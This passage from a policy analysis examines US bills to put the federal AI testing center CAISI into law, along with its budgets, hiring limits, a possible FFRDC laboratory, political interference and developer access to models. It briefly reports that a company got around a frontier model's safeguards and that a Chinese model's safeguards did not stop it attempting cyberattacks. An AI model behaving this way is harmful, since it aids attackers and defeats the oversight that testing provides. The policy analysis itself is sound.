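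The Senate bill S. 3952 would place most of its testing in a separate program, which NIST and the Energy Department would run together for seven years. Developers could volunteer their models, and the program could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories to study autonomous hacking and weapons threats. A secrecy rule could hinder this work, because only NIST and the company that provides confidential material may see it. Read literally, the rule excludes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons experts, who are the best reason to involve the laboratories.

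In April 2026, California representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included CAISI in a much longer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) (H.R. 8516). The bill would authorize $10 million for CAISI for one year, about what it already had. NIST's director, or someone the director chose, would run the center. Under the bill, the center "may" carry out evaluations, among other activities, so the bill would give the existing office a legal basis without requiring it to do much more.

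Five weeks later Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that gave the office a very different role. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have CAISI license private auditors to check whether frontier developers follow the draft's safety rules and whether their precautions are good enough. CAISI would review the audits, discipline bad auditors and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. A developer that broke the transparency rules could be liable for up to $1 million per day for each violation.

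CAISI would then supervise other testers as well as run its own tests. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 for this work. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and spend the fees without a congressional appropriation.

One clause bars governments from regulating a company on the basis of information it gave CAISI. That seems to conflict with another provision, under which CAISI is supposed to pass on evidence from audits for enforcement. The drafters would need to make clear which rule prevails.

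The draft would establish CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, but it does not require NIST to house the office.

Parts of the draft soon became separate bills. On 18 June, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) (H.R. 9363), which deals only with the center. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and transparency reports, followed on 23 July. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) traces it to the same draft. The bill would put heavier duties on bigger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

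Splitting the draft probably makes the center's bill, H.R. 9363, easier to pass, since it imposes no requirements on companies. But the split leaves the bill without the fees that could have supported a larger office.

| Text (all 2026) | Home | Powers | Money authorized | Special hiring | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 (February) | NIST | Voluntary tests and guidance; no new enforcement power | No sum in the center's section | Raises NIST's limit from 15 experts to 30 | None in the center's section; testbeds end after 7 years |
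| H.R. 8516 (April) | NIST | Voluntary tests and guidance; no new enforcement power | $10 million for 2027 | Extends NIST's existing authority by 2 years | 6 years after enactment |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Commerce | Licenses auditors; refers cases to the attorney general | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No limit on numbers | 3 years after enactment |
| H.R. 9363 (committee text, June) | NIST | Voluntary tests; no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | 15 experts for the center | 5 years after enactment |

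### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026, a week after it was introduced. Members worked from a replacement text dated 22 June, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though a line at the end still uses the old name. The word "safety" does not appear in the text, although Obernolte's bill with Lieu had used it repeatedly eight weeks earlier.

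The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the center in NIST and three months to appoint a qualified director, filling a post that was vacant in November 2026. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the NSC, which is a more modest version of the emergency role in CAISI+.

Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would also assess models from adversary countries and compare them with American ones.

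Within 180 days, the center and several other agencies would have to publish a definition of the systems the bill covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities. They could update it whenever the director saw fit. The bill itself sets no computing threshold. This approach is more sensible than the fixed number of calculations in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

The director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power. The House Science Committee majority's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists this among the bill's advantages, on the grounds that it preserves NIST's nonregulatory role.

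A second restriction would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. The purpose is presumably to make companies more open with the testers. It is unclear from the text whether the center's own test results count as information provided by the company. If they do, and a test found that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, Commerce's export-control bureau could not rely on that result for a directive like the one that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

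The public might not learn the result either. The director may publish evaluations but does not have to, and would need the company's consent to release anything the company had provided.

Under the staffing provision, the secretary could hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection". The same subsection also covers the center's ordinary employees, so on a strict reading the center could have only 15 people. Roll Call describes the limit as a cap on "critical technical experts", which is almost certainly what the sponsors meant.

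NIST as a whole can already hire up to 15 experts on similar terms. H.R. 9363 would give the center 15 of its own. That would help an office this small, but it is far below the 80 to 150 technical staff FAS had in mind.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The six-year total of $120 million is less than FAS's lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+, which excludes running costs.

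The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years, but the center's legal basis would end five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, that basis would lapse in January 2032, less than four months into the sixth fiscal year. CAISI could presumably continue without it, as it does now.

The secretary could also study whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency. Either change is worth considering because NIST's reputation rests on careful, open measurement work, while the center would do much of its testing quickly and in secret. The head of a separate agency would also have more influence in Washington. The study would also recommend funding levels and any new powers.

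But the study is optional and has no deadline. It would consider only options inside the Commerce Department, so Congress could not use it to judge whether an FFRDC or the Energy Department would do better.

### Changes in committee

The House Science Committee says its members adopted three additions to the bill by voice vote. They did not change the parts that determine the center's size. One addition, from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was work on standards for AI agents. Another, from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, was research on explaining how models reach their answers.

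The third addition, from California Democrat George Whitesides, would have the center assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. It may be the most important of the three, because such systems could advance AI faster than testers can follow. It would also be hard to carry out under voluntary agreements, since the companies hold most of the evidence.

Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities but said nobody could yet know the right figure. The amounts in measures he sponsored had varied over two months: $10 million for the center in one bill, $100 million a year in a draft, $20 million a year in another bill, and then $100 million again in the amendment.

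### What a larger office would still lack

Any of these bills would give the testers a firmer legal position, and most would make it easier to hire specialists. H.R. 9363 also provides for classified tests and a research program on measuring what AI systems can do. S. 3952 would add the national laboratories' computers and scientists, though its secrecy rule might keep information from the laboratories. These changes might be enough for an office that mainly runs tests other people have designed.

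A laboratory would need much more equipment. The bills' provisions on the center set aside no money for a secure facility like the one in the CAISI+ plan, and $20 million a year could not pay for one. The center would have to borrow classified computers or test models on their developers' machines. Like the NAIL plan, the bills reserve no share of the budget for long-term research.

The center's future would also be less secure than an FFRDC's. A sponsoring agency can renew an FFRDC's agreement on its own, but under H.R. 9363 Congress would have to pass another law to extend the center.

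The Federation of American Scientists proposed a better plan. It also had a five-year start, but it included a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a National Academies study of the quality of the center's science. Congress would then make the core functions permanent. H.R. 9363 requires the commerce secretary to report to Congress every year but does not provide for outside review.

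Except under the June draft, companies could still refuse everything. By October 2026 Cantwell no longer thought this was enough. Her new principles for regulating AI, covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), call for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI as concerns*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) explains that she meant them to guide both new laws and executive action. The bill she sponsored in February would need a thorough rewrite to fit them, because its testing program cannot require anyone to disclose information.

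## Hiring, cost and speed

The mandatory testing Cantwell now wants would need many more testers than CAISI has. An FFRDC could pay them more than the civil service can, but setting one up would take longer than expanding CAISI. Either option would cost much more than Congress has been spending.

### Pay

In its memo on the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and senior researchers at least five times. The 2026 cap for most civil servants is $197,200 (Federal Register, *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay*, 2025), which is also the top of the Commerce Department's highest pay band (*Standard Pay Tables*, 2026). By FAS's multiples, that is about $394,000 for a new PhD and at least $986,000 for a senior researcher.

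The federal salary figures in this comparison are reliable, but the company figures are harder to check because AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, whose value can change a lot in a year. FAS also compares companies' total compensation with federal salaries alone, leaving out the government's pension and health contributions. This exaggerates the gap, although a federal pension would not make up for nearly $800,000 a year.

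Some civil servants can earn more than the ordinary pay cap. CAISI+, the enlarged CAISI that FAS proposed, would use the government's scale for senior scientists and offer retention bonuses. That scale goes up to $228,000, or $209,600 at agencies without a certified appraisal system, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) from OPM, the federal personnel office. H.R. 9363, the House bill to put CAISI into law, would let 15 experts earn up to the vice president's salary, officially $292,300. The bill seems to mean this official rate, although a pay freeze was keeping the vice president's actual pay lower in January 2026.

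An FFRDC's operator can pay its staff whatever it likes, but it can charge the government for no more than $695,000 of each person's 2026 pay, including salary, bonuses and deferred pay. Two consultants, Shire and Buchanan (2026), calculated this limit in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*. They used the formula that Congress set in 2013, which raises the limit each year in line with the cost of employing people. The limit applies to every contractor employee at every executive agency, according to the White House (2024), so it would cover NAIL.

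The table shows how far each ceiling goes toward closing the gap between the ordinary federal cap and FAS's estimates of company pay.

| Arrangement | Ceiling in 2026 | Gap closed for a new PhD | Gap closed for a senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service | $197,200 | 0% | 0% |
| Senior scientific scale (CAISI+) | $228,000 | 16% | 4% |
| H.R. 9363, up to 15 people | $292,300 | 48% | 12% |
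| FFRDC, chargeable to the government | $695,000 | 100% | 63% |

In theory, an FFRDC could match the companies' pay for new PhDs and offer senior researchers almost two thirds of what the companies pay. The head of an agency can also approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers with critical skills, so the commerce secretary could in principle approve higher pay for a few people.

The budget would run out long before most staff reached the ceiling. The Software Engineering Institute, the FFRDC that FAS uses as its model for a full-size NAIL, spends about $130 million a year. At the $695,000 ceiling, that would pay for 187 people, with nothing left for computers or a building. Auditors also check that pay below the ceiling is reasonable for the job. Congress would have to fund these salaries, and its ordinary members, who earn $174,000, might be reluctant to defend paying a researcher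 at a government laboratory four times as much.

The operator could add its own money. A rich university might do that for a few star researchers, but a nonprofit would probably need donations.

Pay isn't the only obstacle to hiring. An FFRDC, like a government agency, could hardly let its staff keep shares in AI companies while they tested those companies' unreleased models. CAISI has also lost two directors. It fired one within days of hiring them in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A higher salary might not have prevented either departure, and good researchers with other offers would notice the turnover.

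CAISI could help show how much pay matters by recording how many candidates decline its job offers and why. H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to report any staffing gaps to Congress every year, which might produce some of this evidence. An existing FFRDC could test the question more directly by advertising a few posts at around $400,000 and seeing who applies. This would not require a new center, because the $695,000 limit already covers existing ones.

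### Staff and computing

The Software Engineering Institute's average cost is about $186,000 per employee ($130 million for roughly 700 staff). At that rate, the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would pay for about 108 people, and the $67 million to $155 million for CAISI+ would pay for about 360 to 835.

These numbers are much too high for an organization that tests frontier models. One new PhD on $394,000 would cost more than two average employees of the institute, even before the laboratory paid for office equipment, computing and security.

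FAS's own plans imply a much higher cost per person. It expects CAISI+ to have 80 to 150 technical staff, plus policy and support staff, or about $420,000 to $720,000 per employee, depending on which jobs count as technical. The pay scale stops at $228,000, so salaries can't explain most of this, and the rest must be largely computing, security and overheads. Mingyan Liu's plan for outside assessors at the Defense Department would cost roughly $530,000 to $860,000 per staff-year.

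Roughly $600,000 per person is therefore a reasonable alternative to the institute's $186,000. The table applies both rates to each plan that is mainly about testing and has an annual figure.

| Proposal | Annual figure | Staff at $186,000 | Staff at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026, for comparison | Up to $10 million | 54 | 17 |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million, for 2027 only | 54 | 17 |
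| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 108 | 33 |
| Outside assessors for Defense | $20 million to $50 million, after $30 million to $75 million in the first year | 108 to 269 | 33 to 83 |
| TACK, the small version of NAIL | A few tens of millions; $30 million assumed here | 162 | 50 |
| CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, after $155 million to $275 million for setup | 361 to 835 | 112 to 258 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, plus fees | 538 | 167 |
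| Full NAIL | No budget; $130 million if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | 700 | 217 |
| Department of Energy AI Act, House version | $300 million | Mostly other work | Mostly other work |
| Department of Energy AI Act, Senate version as introduced | $2.4 billion | Mostly other work | Mostly other work |
| AI Lead Rapid Response Team, TEST AI Act, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Future of AI Innovation Act (center's section) | None given | – | – |

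Samuel Hammond's Manhattan Project has no annual budget either, only a rough total of several billion dollars.

The higher rate fits TACK well, since FAS expects it to have dozens of staff. It may be too high for the H.R. 9363 center, which could borrow classified computers. If the center spent $5 million a year on computing and paid all 15 of its experts the maximum, the experts would cost about $4.4 million before benefits. The remaining $10.6 million would pay for 57 people at the institute's rate, for a total staff of 72, which is enough for a useful testing office but not for a national laboratory.

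Borrowing computers also costs money, and the TEST AI Act would leave that cost with the Energy Department. FAS puts the running costs of Oak Ridge's main supercomputing center at $200 million to $300 million a year. If CAISI used 5% of the center, its share would be $10 million to $15 million, at least as much as its whole budget.

The best check on these estimates is the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which already does this kind of work. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies around $80 million. That is near the bottom of the range for CAISI+ and about four times what H.R. 9363 would authorize.

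Congress could find some of the money within NIST. For fiscal 2026, it set aside at least $55 million for the agency's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI is not guaranteed any of that $10 million. Even the full $55 million would not cover the lowest running cost for CAISI+, and using it all would leave nothing for NIST's other AI work.

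The $20 million in H.R. 9363 does not seem to come from an estimate of what testing costs. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, Roll Call reported. Obernolte expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

Liu's plan would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million per evaluation. At $10 million a year, CAISI's budget from November 2023 to May 2026 would total about $25 million, or roughly $600,000 for each of its first 40 evaluations, and that money also paid for plenty of other work. CAISI's evaluations may have been cheaper because they were more efficient or because they were less thorough. A breakdown from CAISI of the staff time and computing used in a few evaluations would show which, and would be more useful to Congress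 than another think tank estimate.

### How long a new center takes

Commerce published its first notice for the National Cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, in September 2014. FAS says the Department of Homeland Security's centers typically took 12 to 18 months from the notice of intent to full operation. Homeland Security announced one of them in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009.

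The 17 months end with a signed contract, so the two figures measure slightly different things. After signing, a laboratory still has to hire people, get them security clearances and install computers. MITRE already operated six other FFRDCs when it won the Commerce contract, according to NIST. A university or AI-testing nonprofit that had never run one would probably be slower.

The new procurement rules won't save much time. Even if Congress waived the 90-day notice, a process as long as the last one would still take 14 months. Choosing an operator and negotiating the contract presumably took up most of the last process.

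AI models can improve a lot in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. If Commerce had published its first notice for NAIL the day the test came out and moved as fast as it did in 2013, it would sign the contract in August 2027.

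ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly useless for telling the best models apart, although it doesn't measure dangerous abilities such as building a weapon. A laboratory that spent its first year building tests for the models of 2026 might open with tests that can barely distinguish the best models.

This is a good argument against relying on a new center for urgent work, but a weaker one against building it at all. Secure rooms and experienced staff stay useful much longer than any particular test. A laboratory that opens in 2028 would be late, but it would still be useful if the government still needs to evaluate AI models in 2030.

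CAISI+ might not be faster, since FAS expected it to take at least 18 months to reach full capacity, but CAISI could keep testing models in the meantime.

### Adding a task to an existing center

The fastest way to get FFRDC staff onto the problem is to give a new task to a center already under contract. NIST's open-ended contract with MITRE for the cybersecurity center was designed to let NIST order work as needed, and it began with three tasks worth about $29 million. UMBC, a Maryland university that worked with MITRE on the center, put the contract's maximum value at $5 billion. NIST renewed the arrangement in October 2024 for another five years, according to MITRE (2024).

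Unless the renewal drastically lowered that maximum, a program the size of TACK would fit well within it. NIST would still have to secure the funding, because the maximum is only a limit on spending under the contract.

The new work would also have to fit the center's purpose. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks would fit a cybersecurity center easily, but testing whether it can help someone make a biological virus would not. Changing the center's basic purpose would bring back many of the formalities that Commerce was trying to avoid.

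The center would still need cleared specialists, suitable computers and the developers' cooperation, so it probably could not start as quickly as the emergency response team did in 1988. An existing center might also struggle to use its freedom to set salaries, because engineers who had worked there for 20 years and earned much less would probably object if it hired a new PhD for $394,000.

The one-year pilot that Liu suggested for the Defense Department's centers would provide better evidence on speed than any of these precedents. The department could record how long a center took to go from the task order to its first usable report, and how many of the delays came from hiring, computing or access to the model. Before Commerce can create NAIL, it must show that existing sources could not meet its needs, which would be harder if the pilot produced a report in three months. If the report took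 a year, founding a new center would seem much less slow by comparison.

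## Independence and access to models

A laboratory would achieve little if officials could suppress its results or developers could withhold their models, even if it opened on time and paid well. CAISI lost much of its control over its own leadership and publications in 2026, so its record is the best evidence of how political pressure affects a government testing office. That record also helps show which of these problems an outside operator could have prevented.

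### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it gave the job to Chris Fall instead, while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction and that Fall would bring "scientific leadership". The choice was defensible, since Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote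 in an August letter that many people blamed this hostility for Burns's removal (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Commerce may instead have worried about a conflict of interest, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models and those of its rivals. But it presumably already knew where Burns had worked when it made the offer.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors, and asked Secretary Lutnick why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as acting director of CAISI.

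The reported order to stop publishing came between the two departures. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter asked the White House to let the research appear "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

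Budd supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He argued for publication on the grounds that CAISI had revealed serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. He addressed his letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He sent only a copy to Lutnick, who is formally in charge of CAISI, presumably because he thought the White House had made the decision.

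The halt was only partial at first. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject specifically assigned to it in the AI Action Plan. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. One joint report is too little evidence to show what the rule was, or whether there was a consistent one.

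In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but both describe efforts to have CAISI personnel report to the White House.

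### The administration's reasons

A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for the October plan, because they had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the office about six months earlier, which would be roughly the same month as Burns's removal.

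This has some merit. Several agencies share the testing of frontier models, and an evaluation is of little use if the officials deciding what to do about a model see it too late. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News also mentions a hope that a closer connection to Trump would bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Publishing can also do harm, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers.

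These are good reasons to tell the White House quickly and keep some details secret, but much weaker reasons to publish nothing. Computer security researchers often face the same problem, and usually withhold the details of a flaw until someone has fixed it. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said instead that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

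The export-control directive against Anthropic in June shows why published results matter. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, the directive came after another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests. It was not based on a systematic evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently. The government later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining what had changed.

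None of this proves that the administration was punishing Anthropic, but outsiders could have judged whether Fable 5 was more dangerous if CAISI had published comparable tests of both models. The episode also shows that pressure from companies is hard to separate from pressure from the White House, because a company can complain directly to the White House.

Details of the testing framework itself are also secret. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four agencies for records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies had joined and what law it rested on. The lawsuit did not concern CAISI's unpublished reports. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) adds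 that two of the leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. Their investors would want to know how the government decides which models can go on sale.

*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The hacking benchmarks may well need to be secret, but it is harder to see why the public can't know what the companies have agreed to.

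### Would an FFRDC have been freer?

An FFRDC would have given Burns more protection because its director works for the operator, so Commerce could not have replaced him at will. That protection may matter more after recent Supreme Court decisions. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that two of them, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A university's employees are not federal officials, so the president cannot simply dismiss them.

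The government has other ways to remove someone, though. The Energy Department normally has to approve an operator's choice of laboratory director, and Commerce could ask for the same right. The government also decides who gets a security clearance. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. This ended his work as a government adviser, even though he was a consultant and not a civil servant. An AI laboratory director who lost a clearance could no longer supervise the laboratory's classified tests.

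An operator would have offered less protection against the order to stop publishing, because sponsors often control publication through the contract. Standard Defense Department terms, for example, require contractors to get an official's approval before releasing even unclassified information about their work, except for fundamental research. Commerce could agree to better terms, such as a right to publish anything unclassified after a 60-day security review. This might be the most valuable clause in the agreement, but it would need the consent of an administration that has reportedly stopped its own office from publishing. An FFRDC could also make records harder to obtain, since a contractor's files can fall outside freedom-of-information law.

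An operator would not have kept the White House out of the laboratory's management either. CAISI would supervise the proposed National AI Laboratory (NAIL), so if CAISI's senior officials moved to the White House, the White House would in effect supervise the laboratory too. The Federation of American Scientists called an FFRDC "independent of commercial interests", which refers to independence from companies, not from the government.

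A five-year agreement could outlast the president who signed it, but it would give a laboratory only limited protection, because Congress provides the money one year at a time and the sponsor assigns the work. A laboratory that annoyed its sponsor could keep its contract but have very little to do. The damage can also be gradual. Histories of the RAND Corporation, which still runs several FFRDCs, suggest that its dependence on federal money and the movement of staff to and from government weakened it over the decades.

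An FFRDC would make interference slower and more visible. It probably would have kept its director in April 2026, but it probably would have stopped publishing in June if its sponsor had insisted.

The laboratory's protection from AI companies' influence also has gaps. The sponsoring agreement can stop the laboratory from taking developers' money, but the university that runs it may accept gifts, research grants and free computing from AI companies for other departments, and its professors may consult for them. Laboratory staff may also hope to work for one of these companies later, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it.

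CAISI starts with an advantage in independence because its staff are subject to stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Federal law makes it a crime for civil servants to take part in government decisions that affect their own financial interests, but the law generally does not cover contractors' employees. Commerce would have to write equivalent rules into its agreement with the laboratory's operator, and should probably require the operator to disclose all its income from AI developers.

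### Evaluators outside government

If the government can put pressure on both its offices and its contractors, the obvious remedy is to have someone else pay for the work. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, takes this idea furthest in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026). The paper proposes a freestanding institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, funded by an endowment that the donors could not take back. The institute would stay away from Washington so that its scholars wouldn't get drawn into the political life they were meant to study.

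Wallsten chose this design after looking at how other institutions had failed. The government changed the AI Safety Institute's name and mission within two years, although he exaggerates in saying it "dismantled" the institute. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though it was very influential and had plenty of outside funding. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely pay for, tends to produce guidance its members can agree on.

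Wallsten uses the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private institution with its own endowment, as a model. Oppenheimer remained its director after losing his security clearance, which supports Wallsten's argument.

Wallsten's proposed institute would study how companies and governments behave rather than test models. For instance, it would check every year whether safety policies actually restrain developers. Wallsten considers it an advantage that this work needs no access to private models, because people who depend on companies for access tend to become agreeable. That is a fair point, but the institute would avoid the access problem by leaving the testing to others.

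An endowed testing laboratory would be far more expensive than Wallsten's institute. If an endowment pays out 4% or 5% a year, the institute would need $240 million to $300 million. A laboratory with the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, around $80 million a year, would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Many of the people who could give that much made their money in technology, some of them from AI. Wallsten recognizes that founders influence an institution most when they create it, and an irrevocable gift does not remove that influence.

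Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would let private auditors do the tests while weakening their ties to AI developers, which now choose their own outside assessors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms and assign them to particular audits, and developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. An auditor could then report unfavorable results without fearing that the developer would hire a more lenient firm next time.

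Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can come to depend on the companies they evaluate. The clearinghouse would fix this, but it would be a federal body, so the court decisions that the article raises concerns about could affect it too. A White House that controlled the clearinghouse could withhold accreditation from a critical auditor or assign the difficult audits to friendly ones. However, the work would be spread across several firms, and silencing all of them would be harder than silencing one office.

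The fees could also mean that industry pays for defining what counts as safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends against this and advises keeping three jobs separate: defining safety, providing the infrastructure and carrying out the evaluations. The clearinghouse could follow this advice by using fees for the audits and public money for any safety standards the auditors apply.

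Some developers have already given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

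METR's staff at Anthropic have a clearer right to publish than the government's testers seem to have had since June. They also see much more of the company than a visiting auditor would, which strongly suggests that organizations outside government can get deep access too.

Developers decide which private evaluators can access their models and on what terms. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and fewer rights to publish than it gives METR. Either company could end these arrangements. Private evaluators may also lack the security clearances they would need to replace the government's nuclear specialists.

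The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September also calls for outside evaluators. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not define independence or specify who is qualified. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the criticism seems right. Under these terms, a firm could help a developer design its safeguards and then give them a good report.

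An independent test can still be inaccurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build. A small auditing firm with excellent conflict-of-interest rules could miss a dangerous capability that a large government laboratory would have found.

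### Getting the models

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a private model. Creating a laboratory would not change that, however good its staff and computers were, because an FFRDC is a contractor and would have no legal authority over other companies.

Access is mainly a problem with closed American models, since Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The developer of a closed model decides what the testers see and for how long. As Sexton points out, it can also leave a voluntary arrangement at any time.

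The largest developers have cooperated, and voluntary agreements have advantages. They can start quickly, and a company's engineers may explain oddities that would take an outsider weeks to understand. A developer that sees its evaluators as colleagues may also share early versions that no law would require it to provide.

A laboratory that relies on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its reports, because the developer may respond to an embarrassing one by offering less access next time, or a less useful version of the model. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company will sometimes accept the risk of an embarrassing report, perhaps because a report that it can't veto is more believable. It is too early to know what either company would do if an evaluator wanted to publish something that could delay a profitable launch.

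A laboratory independent of the White House could find it harder to get access to developers' models. Companies cooperate with CAISI partly because the government behind it can restrict their exports, as Anthropic found in June. A fully independent laboratory could not make that threat, and would have to rely on its reputation and whatever help its sponsor was willing to give. Greater political independence would therefore make a laboratory more dependent on either developers' goodwill or a law requiring access.

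A legal duty to give testers access would solve several of these problems. It would apply to all developers on the same terms, whether or not they welcome testing. Testers could publish bad results without losing access to the next model. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to inspect the bank, so it cannot ask them to leave. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create such a duty for developers of the largest models.

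Requiring companies by law to provide access also has drawbacks. Companies might have their lawyers decide what to hand over, provide only what the law demanded and challenge any further demands in court. Congress would have to define which models the duty covered, and the definition could soon go out of date. Testing could also become slow. Sexton notes that frontier models come out every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision.

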